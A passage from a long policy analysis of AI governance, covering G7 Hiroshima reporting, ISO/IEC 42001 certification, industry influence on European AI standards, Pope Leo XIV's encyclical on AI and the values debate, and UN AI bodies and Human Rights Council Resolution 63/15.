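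By May 2023, governments in more than 70 jurisdictions had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles, according to the OECD's *AI principles*. That is many more jurisdictions than had adhered to the principles, so the count probably includes policies that resemble them but were not much influenced by them. It also measures what governments plan, and provides little information about companies.

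### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 countries, a group of seven large advanced economies, began work on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which they adopted that December. The code sets out 11 actions for developers, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme, which it runs for the G7, to monitor how companies apply the code.

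In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The original form had 39 questions about risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. Companies could write as much as they liked, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. The reports were hard to compare because some described particular models and others described company policy.

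The OECD replaced this form in May 2026 with a simpler one that has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By late November the OECD listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea filed in both years. Only about 20 of the organisations that made the promise appear by name among the 2026 reports. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those missing, though they could still file. No Chinese company has filed. The original rules admitted only organisations from OECD countries, countries that adhere to the Recommendation, and members of a related partnership on AI.

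The OECD publishes the reports as they arrive. It warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and difficult to verify. Many questions asked only whether a company did something, so a company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining what the policy required. Companies seldom separated what they already did from what they planned. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave the least detail and linked to their own documents instead.

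This weakens the commercial reward, because a customer has no reason to pay a careful company more if a careless one can file a similar report. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist a more comparable form because it could expose their weaknesses. Leading AI developers informed the design of the original form, according to Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). Even so, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the form filed a report in the first round.

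Filing a report can still be useful inside a company. Participants told the OECD that it helped them compare themselves with others and clarify who was responsible for what. The OECD (2025) concluded from the first reports that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the OECD based this conclusion on the companies' own accounts.

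Voluntary disclosure also tends to leave out awkward subjects. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI models, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company in the sample mentioned the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. The sample excludes unlisted developers, and a company may manage a risk without disclosing it.

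Saeri and colleagues want companies in reporting schemes to state which risks they face and what they do about each one. They also cite a precedent for making reports compulsory. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. But emissions are easier to report than AI risks, because companies can measure them in tonnes and compare one year with the next.

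### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A certificate adds an outside check, which the Hiroshima reports lack. ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Such a system consists of people, procedures and records, and may involve little software. Organisations of any size that make or use AI can adopt the standard.

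The standard's clauses, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), follow the same order as ISO's standards for quality and information security. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might apply them as follows:

1. It decides which products and departments the system will cover, and works out who has an interest in them, including employers, applicants and regulators.
2. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what.
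3. Staff assess the risks, such as the software ranking women lower than equally qualified men, and choose controls to reduce them. An annex contains a list of controls for reference.
4. They assess separately what the software could do to individuals and to society.
5. The company sets measurable objectives, trains its staff, puts the controls into operation and keeps records.
6. It monitors the results, audits itself, reports to senior managers and corrects what went wrong.

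An auditor from a certification company then compares this system with the standard. The auditor would ask to see the risk assessment, the test records and the minutes of management reviews, and would check whether staff follow the written procedures. If staff had found a fault in March, the auditor would ask who dealt with it and how. The certificate attests that the audited part of the company has a management system that meets the requirements.

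The ISO standard lets each organisation set its own AI objectives, provided they are consistent with its own policy, so a certificate does not attest that the software is fair. Suppose one company aims to keep the gap between men's and women's selection rates below 2 percentage points, and another allows 15. Both could document their objectives, meet them and obtain a certificate. A company can also limit the management system to some of its departments, so a buyer needs to check that the certificate covers the product for sale.

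A buyer may learn little more than that the company holds a certificate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that companies with similar certificates for information security commonly share the audit reports only with people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Genesys, which sells customer service software, tells customers in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that certification shows it applies the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". An auditor can confirm that the controls are in place, but whether they ensure responsible use depends on what they are and how well they work.

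Certifying processes makes sense because no single limit on errors would suit a hiring tool, a cancer scanner and a chatbot, and any limit might soon be out of date. A process standard at least requires an organization to look for harm and record what it finds, and a court or customer can use those records later. Most companies in UNESCO's disclosure study reported no impact assessment for AI, so many would have to do more than they now disclose to earn the certificate.

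The European Commission nevertheless found the standard unsuitable for showing that a company meets the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, it said that the two texts have different overall objectives and definitions of risk. ISO and IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative, so the chance that a product will sell badly also counts as a risk. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A month later, the European standards bodies approved the ISO/IEC text, without changes, as a voluntary European standard. A company can therefore be certified under that standard and still have to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

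IEEE 7000, a 2021 ethics standard from the engineers' association IEEE, gives designers a process for identifying the values of the people a system affects and turning those values into design requirements. IEEE 7001, from the same year, defines levels of transparency that a tester can check in the system itself. A customer who wants to know about a particular product might learn more from such a test than from a certificate for the company's management.

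### Who writes the standards

National standards bodies send delegates to the ISO and IEC committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 is writing the standards that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Delegates often work for companies that will have to follow the standards they help write.

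In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and public documents to identify 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

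The Commission cites a different count, from a March 2025 questionnaire within JTC 21, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both results could be right, because a self-employed consultant might appear under consultancies in one and independents in the other. Neither is complete enough to settle the matter. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants with their employers, and the Commission says it has no official figures.

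The number of seats may matter less than how companies use them. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that companies also offer their internal policies as material for a first draft. If the final standard stays close to a company's policy, that company can comply at little extra cost, while its competitors may have to change their practices.

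The Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. A committee of lawyers and campaigners could easily demand a test that nobody knows how to perform. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, also see an important role for such standards in spreading good practice. Large companies do not control every position. An association of small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management, and the EU pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part. The trade unions' grant averages €366,000 a year for standards work in every field, including AI, which would pay for only a few full-time experts. All stakeholders in the member countries can also comment on each draft during its public enquiry,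 according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

Capture means that an industry controls the body that sets its rules and uses that control to weaken them. Counting members cannot show that companies weakened the standards. Comments by JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, are stronger evidence. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements, and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests a possible reason, since following that international standard would have cost companies less than meeting a separate European one.

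But the Commission's decision also shows that a public authority can resist. It reviewed all the European drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. It can also refuse to give a finished standard legal effect, whereas no public authority has a comparable veto over what ISO and IEC publish. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in November 2026 but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Karen Yeung, a law professor, and her co-author Shaw would go further, arguing in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the Commission should itself oversee the specifications for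 politically contested digital products.

### Whether certified good conduct pays

There is little evidence so far that buyers reward certified companies. Bogen and colleagues found that some small developers listed the many standards they followed to look more mature than their size suggested, so these companies evidently expect customers to care. DQS, which sells certification, says in *ISO 42001 explained* that certification is quickly becoming a recognised way to demonstrate responsible AI. It also says that the arrangements for accreditation, in which an outside body checks the certifiers, are still taking shape. In UNESCO's disclosure study, very few companies named an ISO or IEC standard as the framework they follow. If certificates were already winning many contracts, more companies would probably advertise them, though most companies in that sample buy AI rather than sell it.

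Using public procurement as an incentive is still mostly a proposal. Bogen and colleagues suggested in January 2026 that governments and large companies could favour suppliers with good Hiroshima reports, but they gave no example of a contract won that way. The OECD did not mention any such advantage when it announced the new form in May.

Even a certificate that brought in a lot of business might not change how a company treats safety. In the earlier example of two competing companies, dropping a safeguard earned a company 3 or 4 units more, depending on its rival. Suppose a certificate is worth 5 units in extra sales. If the company can drop the safeguard and keep the certificate, it still gains by dropping the safeguard. If it would lose the certificate, it does better to keep the safeguard, earning 13 units instead of 12 against a careful rival and 7 instead of 5 against a careless one.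 But if an auditor would notice only one time in four, the expected loss is just 1.25 units, and the company again gains by dropping the safeguard.

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably closer to the case in which the company keeps its certificate. If the company's own procedures require two months of tests before each release, skipping them is a breach an auditor could find, but if they require only two weeks, the company can release the model after two weeks and remain certified.

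Buyers could close part of this gap by naming the tests they want. A hospital could require its supplier to include the diagnostic software in the scope of the certificate, write specific tests into the software's release procedure and share the audit report in confidence. A supplier that skipped those tests would then risk losing the certificate and the contract. Buyers have less reason to insist when the harm falls on others, such as applicants wrongly rejected by an employer's hiring software. A public employment service has more reason to ask for such tests, because it is supposed to help the job seekers it ranks.

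## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and the question of whose values are universal

Microsoft and IBM signed a Vatican text on AI ethics in February 2020, almost two years before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, even though the Catholic Church cannot fine AI companies or withdraw a certificate from them. Pope Leo XIV has since made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a long letter of papal teaching, and has taken his argument to UNESCO and to a meeting of AI scientists. His campaign is a test of whether moral authority can change what companies do. It also revives the question of whether values from one tradition can be valid for everyone.

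### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that mostly studies medical ethics, sponsored the Rome Call. Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* lists the first signatories as Brad Smith of Microsoft and John Kelly of IBM, along with the academy's president, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. They endorsed six principles. Everyone should be able to understand AI systems (transparency), and the systems should not discriminate against anyone (inclusion). Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does (accountability). The systems should not follow or create biases (impartiality). The last two principles are that systems should work reliably and that they should be secure and respect users' privacy.

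Companies could easily accept most of the Call's principles, since surveys of ethics documents are full of similar ones. One sentence, quoted in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020), is more demanding: AI "must never be used to exploit people in any way". A strict reader could apply that to a good deal of online advertising. But the Call has no inspectors or penalties. Tech Monitor describes the signatories as committing only to "consider" the principles, although in the Call's own wording they promise to follow them.

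Both the companies and the Vatican had something to gain. When IBM signed, its head of AI ethics, Francesca Rossi, said the Vatican was an expert on values rather than technology, Tech Monitor reported. The Vatican gained an audience, because the industry would probably not have noticed the Call without the two companies, CMSWire observed. A private meeting with the Pope is also good publicity for a company, whatever it does afterwards. The chief executive of the network company Cisco had one with Pope Francis when he signed in April 2024, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*.

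The Call has also spread beyond Christianity. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and representatives of Asian religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* describes a summit where representatives of 36 universities discussed how to put the principles into practice.

Evidence that the Call changed a product is hard to find. Facial recognition is a partial test, because the Call names it as a technology that needs regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. But in the same week Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system for a year. The mass protests over the police killing of George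 Floyd explain all three decisions much better than the Call does.

### What Leo argues in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo dated the encyclical 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended factory workers' right to a fair wage and to form associations. He presented it ten days later. It is 82 pages long, far longer than the Rome Call, and has more authority within the Church. The Vatican's previous major text on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, was a note from two of its departments, whereas an encyclical carries "the full magisterial weight of social teaching", according to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*. The Church expects Catholics to take such teaching seriously, but it creates no legal duty for a company, even one with a Catholic chief executive.

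In the third chapter, which contains most of the argument about AI companies, Leo objects to treating efficiency and profit as the only measures of progress (paragraph 92). His objection goes further than the usual complaint about externalities. Suppose a care home installs monitoring software and cuts its night staff from ten to six. An economist might ask the home to compensate residents for any harm, and would be satisfied if it still made a profit after paying. For Leo, a frail resident's worth doesn't depend on what she costs or produces, so compensation might not be enough.

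Leo rejects the usual argument that AI, like any technology, is neutral because only its users do good or harm with it (104). Software that ranks job applicants supports his view. Before any employer uses it, its designers have decided which past employees count as successful and which mistakes matter most. Leo therefore wants people to be accountable at every stage (105). Otherwise, when a qualified applicant is rejected, the developer can blame the employer's data, the employer can blame the developer, and the manager who made the decision can blame the score.

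In the 2026 encyclical, he also asks for law and independent oversight of what companies do (106). This goes considerably further than the Rome Call of 2020, in which the Vatican invited companies to make a promise.

Paragraph 107 makes the encyclical's most original argument in this debate. Many AI researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems act on human values or intentions, but Leo argues that this is not enough if a few people choose the values. For example, a chatbot with 100 million users might have to advise on whether an elderly parent should move into a nursing home. The company could instruct it to favour the parent's independence or the children's duties. Even if the model followed that instruction perfectly, a small team would have influenced a very large number of families who had no say in the choice.

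Someone has to write the instructions, and a vote among 100 million people would leave the minority with values it rejects. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find principles people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the one true morality. Leo's objection also applies to the Church, since 133 cardinals, all men, elected him. Leo could answer that he is trying to persuade people who are free to ignore him, while a chatbot's users seldom know which values its makers chose.

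Leo also regards data as a shared good (108). This is easy to defend for data such as medical scans, which are useful for training AI only because thousands of patients contributed. Sharing such data would be expensive for companies that treat it as a private advantage, and it could also make AI development less safe. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that don't know their own capabilities take less care when the ceiling on capability is lower. If shared data halved that ceiling by making the teams more alike, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. But if sharing also halved the enmity between the teams, the chance would stay at 50%. Data sharing would therefore work best as part of wider cooperation.

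The encyclical's best-known demand is that the world should "disarm" AI (110), which covers commercial competition as well as weapons. At the presentation, Leo XIV (2026) compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, and said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". The comparison fits a competitive race, which arms control treaties address through mutual limits and inspection. But inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can tell what a company is training in a data centre. Companies also expect AI to earn a profit, which few governments ever expected of their warheads.

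At least one frontier developer welcomed the encyclical. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and not a believer, spoke at the presentation and asked for people outside the companies to be "our earnest, thoughtful, critics", as Angelus News reported. Inviting criticism may bring a company some that it dislikes, but appearing beside the Pope also improves its standing, so a sceptic could reasonably ask what the company later changed.

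Some Catholic commentators were less impressed. InfoVaticana's *The Magnificent Humanitas of Leo XIV, the human and the inhuman* calls the text "almost eternal and difficult to read" and asks whether it changes anything. It also found little discussion of AI in the first press coverage, though that was an early judgment. Supporters emphasise the encyclical's warning about power. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Leo sees AI deepening inequality and concentrating power unless ethical oversight guides it.

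### Paris and Rome, autumn 2026

On 25 September 2026 Leo made the first papal visit to UNESCO since 1980, and UNESCO held a forum on the encyclical the same day. The Holy See has been an observer there since 1952 but has no vote (Arocho Esteves, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*, 2026). A week before the visit, UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, told AFP that he wanted UNESCO to be "a true moderator in this global debate" (Arab News, *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate*, 2026).

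Leo returned to the argument about efficiency, saying that people call computer systems intelligent while they judge other people by their productivity and discard those who have none. He said new technologies must serve people and not become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice" (Stanciuc, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, 2026). He also asked governments to protect children from exploitation online. He did not want to sound hopeless, and on the flight home he told reporters that he could still "sleep at night", though he warned against dismissing the risks (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026).

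In another passage of the Paris speech, quoted in Catholic Culture's *The future depends on respecting the dignity of the human person*, Leo says that peace must come from "an upright will rather than from an unstable balance of interests". He was talking about peace between nations, but the same doubt applies to any scheme that makes good conduct profitable. A company that keeps its safeguards only because the fine for dropping them costs more than they do will drop them when the fine costs less. But a rule that works only for people of good will offers little protection from anyone else.

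A month later, on 30 October, Leo met AI scientists in Rome. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He offered them five considerations, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* gives in English:

1. **The future of AI is not predetermined.** People can guide its uses, change them and, if necessary, refuse them.
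2. **Machines are tools, not persons.** Giving them rights or legal personality could hide human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity".
3. **People must never delegate certain decisions.** Those about life, freedom and the use of force need informed and responsible human oversight.
4. **AI must serve the common good.** Its benefits should reach those who need them most.
5. **The principles need institutions.** The world already knows many of the right principles, but lacks effective bodies, especially international ones, to apply them.

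In the official text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo XIV says under the first consideration that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This comes closer than most published standards to settling the choice between testing and release, because it implies that a company with doubts about its new model should wait. Taken literally, though, it might rule out every large neural network, because developers often cannot predict how these systems will fail. It also does not account for patients who would benefit from an earlier release.

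Under the third, he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Here the English version warns about placing a person on a "target list", while the Italian version refers to a list of suspects. The English wording might therefore seem more relevant to armies, and the Italian to police forces.

Leo called the fifth challenge "perhaps" the most urgent, but Newsday's headline, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026), leaves out "perhaps". He wants shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to contest decisions and repair harm. He did not say which body should do this work or who should pay for it.

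### Whose values are universal?

Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God created every person in his image, as he told UNESCO (Leo XIV, 2026, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*). Billions of people do not believe this, but many of them could still agree with his conclusions, and the case for universal values depends mainly on that possibility. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued in a 2026 interview that moral traditions overlap enough to provide shared values for AI. David Scheffer, an international lawyer, points to an overlap with international law, which governments from many traditions helped to write. Leaders from a range of religions also signed the Rome Call, which is further evidence, although the Vatican had already drafted the text.

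Sceptics reply that a universal text usually reflects the outlook of whoever wrote it. In 1947, the year before the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association asked how such a declaration could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. Most of Africa was then under colonial rule and had no vote on the declaration.

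Scholars of AI have made similar objections. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) argues that Western thought about AI treats a person as a separate, rational individual, while in ubuntu, a southern African ethic, people become persons through their relationships with others. The difference affects what counts as harm. If an app persuades each of 1,000 villagers to sell their data for a fair price, the buyer may learn enough to manipulate the village as a whole, which a standard based on individual consent would miss. Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) adds that foreign companies often present their products as solutions for Africa while they take control of its data and infrastructure.

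A Confucian critic might begin with roles and obligations. If a family buys a robot to care for a grandfather, a rights-based reviewer would check his privacy, safety and consent. A Confucian reviewer would also ask whether the robot would help his children care for him or let them stop visiting. Pak-Hang Wong, who has written on Confucian ethics of technology, warns in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that advocates of human rights in AI have neglected cultural differences. He also sees the opposite danger, that governments and companies will use culture as an excuse, for example by claiming that people in their country don't value privacy. Anyone who makes that claim should have to show that those people agree.

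Leo's position doesn't fall entirely on the Western side of this argument. In paragraph 99 he lists things that machines lack, including a body, joy and pain, and the capacity to mature through relationships, and he describes the common good as the social form of human dignity. This emphasis on relationships is closer to ubuntu than to a concern with individual privacy. His claim that machines have no experiences is disputed. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. Someone who accepts that argument can still want a human being to be liable when a machine injures a customer.

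### Three possible foundations

Human rights are the most developed foundation for a shared standard. They are claims that every person has by being human, such as the right to privacy or to a fair trial. Courts have spent decades working out what many of them mean, and governments have adapted them to different traditions. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981, for example, includes duties to family and community and rights that belong to whole peoples. But human rights law mainly binds states, so it usually applies to companies only through national law. It also works better for harms to identifiable victims than for harms such as a general loss of trust in what people read.

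In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described a different foundation, overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles for their own reasons. A Catholic may want a human to review loan refusals because the applicant is made in God's image, a Confucian because officials owe people proper treatment, and a secular liberal because the applicant has a right to an explanation. After UNESCO consulted thinkers about human rights in 1947, the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain similarly said that they could agree on a list of rights provided that nobody asked them why.

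Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps only while it lacks the power to win. His distinction resembles Leo's contrast between an upright will and a balance of interests. Companies that supported common safeguards on their own moral grounds would have some reason to keep them even after one company took the lead. But Rawls was writing about citizens of a democratic society with shared institutions, which the world as a whole does not have. People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it means, as they do with transparency and fairness.

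Minimal prohibitions require the least agreement, because people who disagree about what makes a good life may still agree that certain acts are wrong. Leo's rule against leaving a decision to kill to a machine is a good candidate for such agreement. A prohibition can also be easier to check than a broad ideal if its terms are clear. Leo's rule, for example, needs to establish whether a human has made the decision when a soldier has four seconds to approve a target chosen by software. His demand for "effective, informed" oversight suggests that a human has not.

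The choice of foundation matters to a company deciding whether to test a model for two more months. Standards based on human rights would require the tests if the model could seriously endanger someone's rights. An overlapping consensus would probably support careful testing without specifying how long it should last. A short list of prohibitions would not affect the decision unless the model was intended for a forbidden use. The values that are easiest to share therefore don't affect most commercial decisions.

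### What moral authority can do without jurisdiction

The Pope can still affect a company's costs by influencing people the company needs. Voters are probably the most important of these, because they can change the law. *Rerum Novarum* is a useful precedent. It encouraged Catholic trade unions, and in the United States the priest John Ryan used it to argue for a living wage in a 1906 book. He then campaigned for the minimum wage law that Minnesota passed in 1913, which employers had to obey even if they had never read the encyclical. But the law came 22 years after the encyclical, and the Church deserves only part of the credit because labour unions and other reformers wanted the law too.

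Staff can act sooner. Suppose that releasing a model two months early is worth $100 million to a company, and that replacing a senior researcher costs $2 million. Fifty researchers would have to leave to cancel out the gain. That is a lot, but the threat is stronger if they would join a more careful rival and improve its products. A moral argument may also work without resignations if it persuades the manager who sets the release date.

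Religious investors have used their shares in a similar way. In 1971 the Episcopal Church, a Protestant church in the United States, asked General Motors to leave South Africa because of apartheid. Very few other shareholders supported the proposal. The company left in 1986, after years of wider protest, poor business there and new American sanctions. The religious shareholders could not force the decision, but they made the issue respectable in boardrooms long before companies lost money by ignoring it.

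The Vatican has been talking to business leaders directly. Some attended a three-day forum at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo in June 2026, according to InfoVaticana's *Artificial intelligence, ecology and global leadership* (2026). Vatican City State reports that a technology investor and the co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, discussed the encyclical at an event. Neither account describes a company changing its products as a result.

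Moral pressure also affects companies unevenly, because it depends on whether their staff, customers and investors listen. Catholics are a tiny minority in China, where some of the main competitors of American developers are based. If Leo persuaded only one company to keep a costly safeguard, that company would lose out to its rival, like the regulated company in the earlier example. He would have to persuade both companies, or enough governments to make the safeguard mandatory for both.

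## The United Nations in 2026: common principles and divided votes

The United Nations is the obvious place to persuade many governments at once. Each of its 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto them. In practice, the UN cannot bind the United States or China to a rule about AI unless both accept it.

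### What the new UN bodies can decide

Governments described the UN's role in AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact, which is not legally binding, links AI governance to human rights and to a fairer distribution of the technology. Governments also agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, both of which an advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed.

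Working out the details took almost another year. Diplomats began consultations in January 2025 and had gone through the draft five times by mid-May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. One issue was who would choose the scientists. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a May version in which a separate committee of 20 would have appointed them. In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the secretary-general recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, so governments still make the final decision.

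The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could conclude that untested models have harmed patients, for example, but it should not tell governments to require tests. It has no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

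When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The Panel has two American and two Chinese members. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that Ukraine abstained because one member is Russian.

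The Panel released a preliminary report that July. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presents evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions, and underlines an urgent need for guardrails. They work for an organisation that campaigns for AI policy based on human rights, so they may have emphasised findings that support their case. If their summary is fair, the Panel has already come close to prescribing policy.

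It presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the Dialogue, governments, companies, scientists and civil society meet for up to two days a year to discuss matters such as safety, human rights, open-source software and how to make national rules compatible. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format". The two chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, but nobody has to act on it. At the first meeting, Guterres announced several voluntary schemes, including a pledge on child safety and a global fund for AI.

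The next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, could produce slightly more. Its chairs have to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas", which will inform a review of the Compact in the Assembly's session starting that September. Governments may also decide then whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Neither body covers military AI, and neither received new money from the UN's regular budget.

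### Resolution 63/15 and the rights at risk

The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states elected by the Assembly, has gone into more detail about what AI can do to people. On 6 October 2026 it adopted Resolution 63/15, which thirteen states from four regions had sponsored, without a vote. Several earlier Council resolutions covered digital technology, but this is the first detailed one about AI alone, as the international lawyer Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

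The lack of a vote is limited evidence of agreement, because a resolution passes this way when no member asks for a vote, and a government with doubts can keep quiet. The United States, which objected strongly to the Panel, also had no seat on the Council.

The resolution refers, sometimes indirectly, to these rights among others. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the text.

| Right | How AI could affect it |
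|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Police software sends more patrols to minority districts because earlier patrols made more arrests there |
| Privacy | An employer infers from an employee's messages that she is pregnant |
| Freedom of opinion and expression | An automatic filter deletes reports of a protest |
| Participation in public affairs | A fake recording of a candidate reaches voters the night before an election |
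| Freedom from violence and harm | An app makes sexual images of a schoolgirl, and classmates use them to threaten her |
| Decent working conditions | Software sets a courier's route without allowing time for breaks |

The Council also mentions the environment, the particular risks to children and victims of racism, and the position of languages with few digital resources. It affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use. It says states should consider human rights when they regulate AI and take appropriate measures against harm, with regard for national contexts and capacities. In the preamble, it calls for knowledge-sharing, technology transfer and access to open models for developing countries.

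The preamble also supports human rights due diligence and impact assessments by states and businesses. A preamble explains a resolution's purpose and usually carries less weight than the numbered paragraphs after it, though neither would legally bind a company here.

Shany welcomes the resolution but finds that it "falls short in several ways". He has more ambitious aims for international law. Shany (2025) had already examined the case for an international bill of human rights for AI in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*. Resolution 63/15 is much weaker than such a bill would be. Each government can decide which measures are "appropriate", and a man who loses his housing benefit because of a faulty algorithm cannot sue under the resolution.

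The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for more a month earlier. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI, and that he called for international red lines. He also wanted common safety limits and independent verification, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026). Verification would matter a great deal for a company under pressure to start selling a finished model, because someone outside the company would judge whether it had tested enough.

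### The Guiding Principles and due diligence

The resolution's provisions on companies draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, developed them over six years of research and consultation. Under the 31 principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. International law already requires states to provide this protection, but companies' responsibility is only soft law, which is not legally binding.

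Human rights due diligence is how a company is supposed to find out whether it is harming anyone and address the harm. For example, a company that sells landlords software for predicting which tenants will stop paying rent would look for possible harm and consult tenants' groups as well as landlords. If the software gave single mothers unfairly low scores, the company would correct it. If a landlord used the scores to evict people who had never missed a payment, the company would pressure the landlord and consider ending the contract. It would then check whether these steps had worked and report on them.

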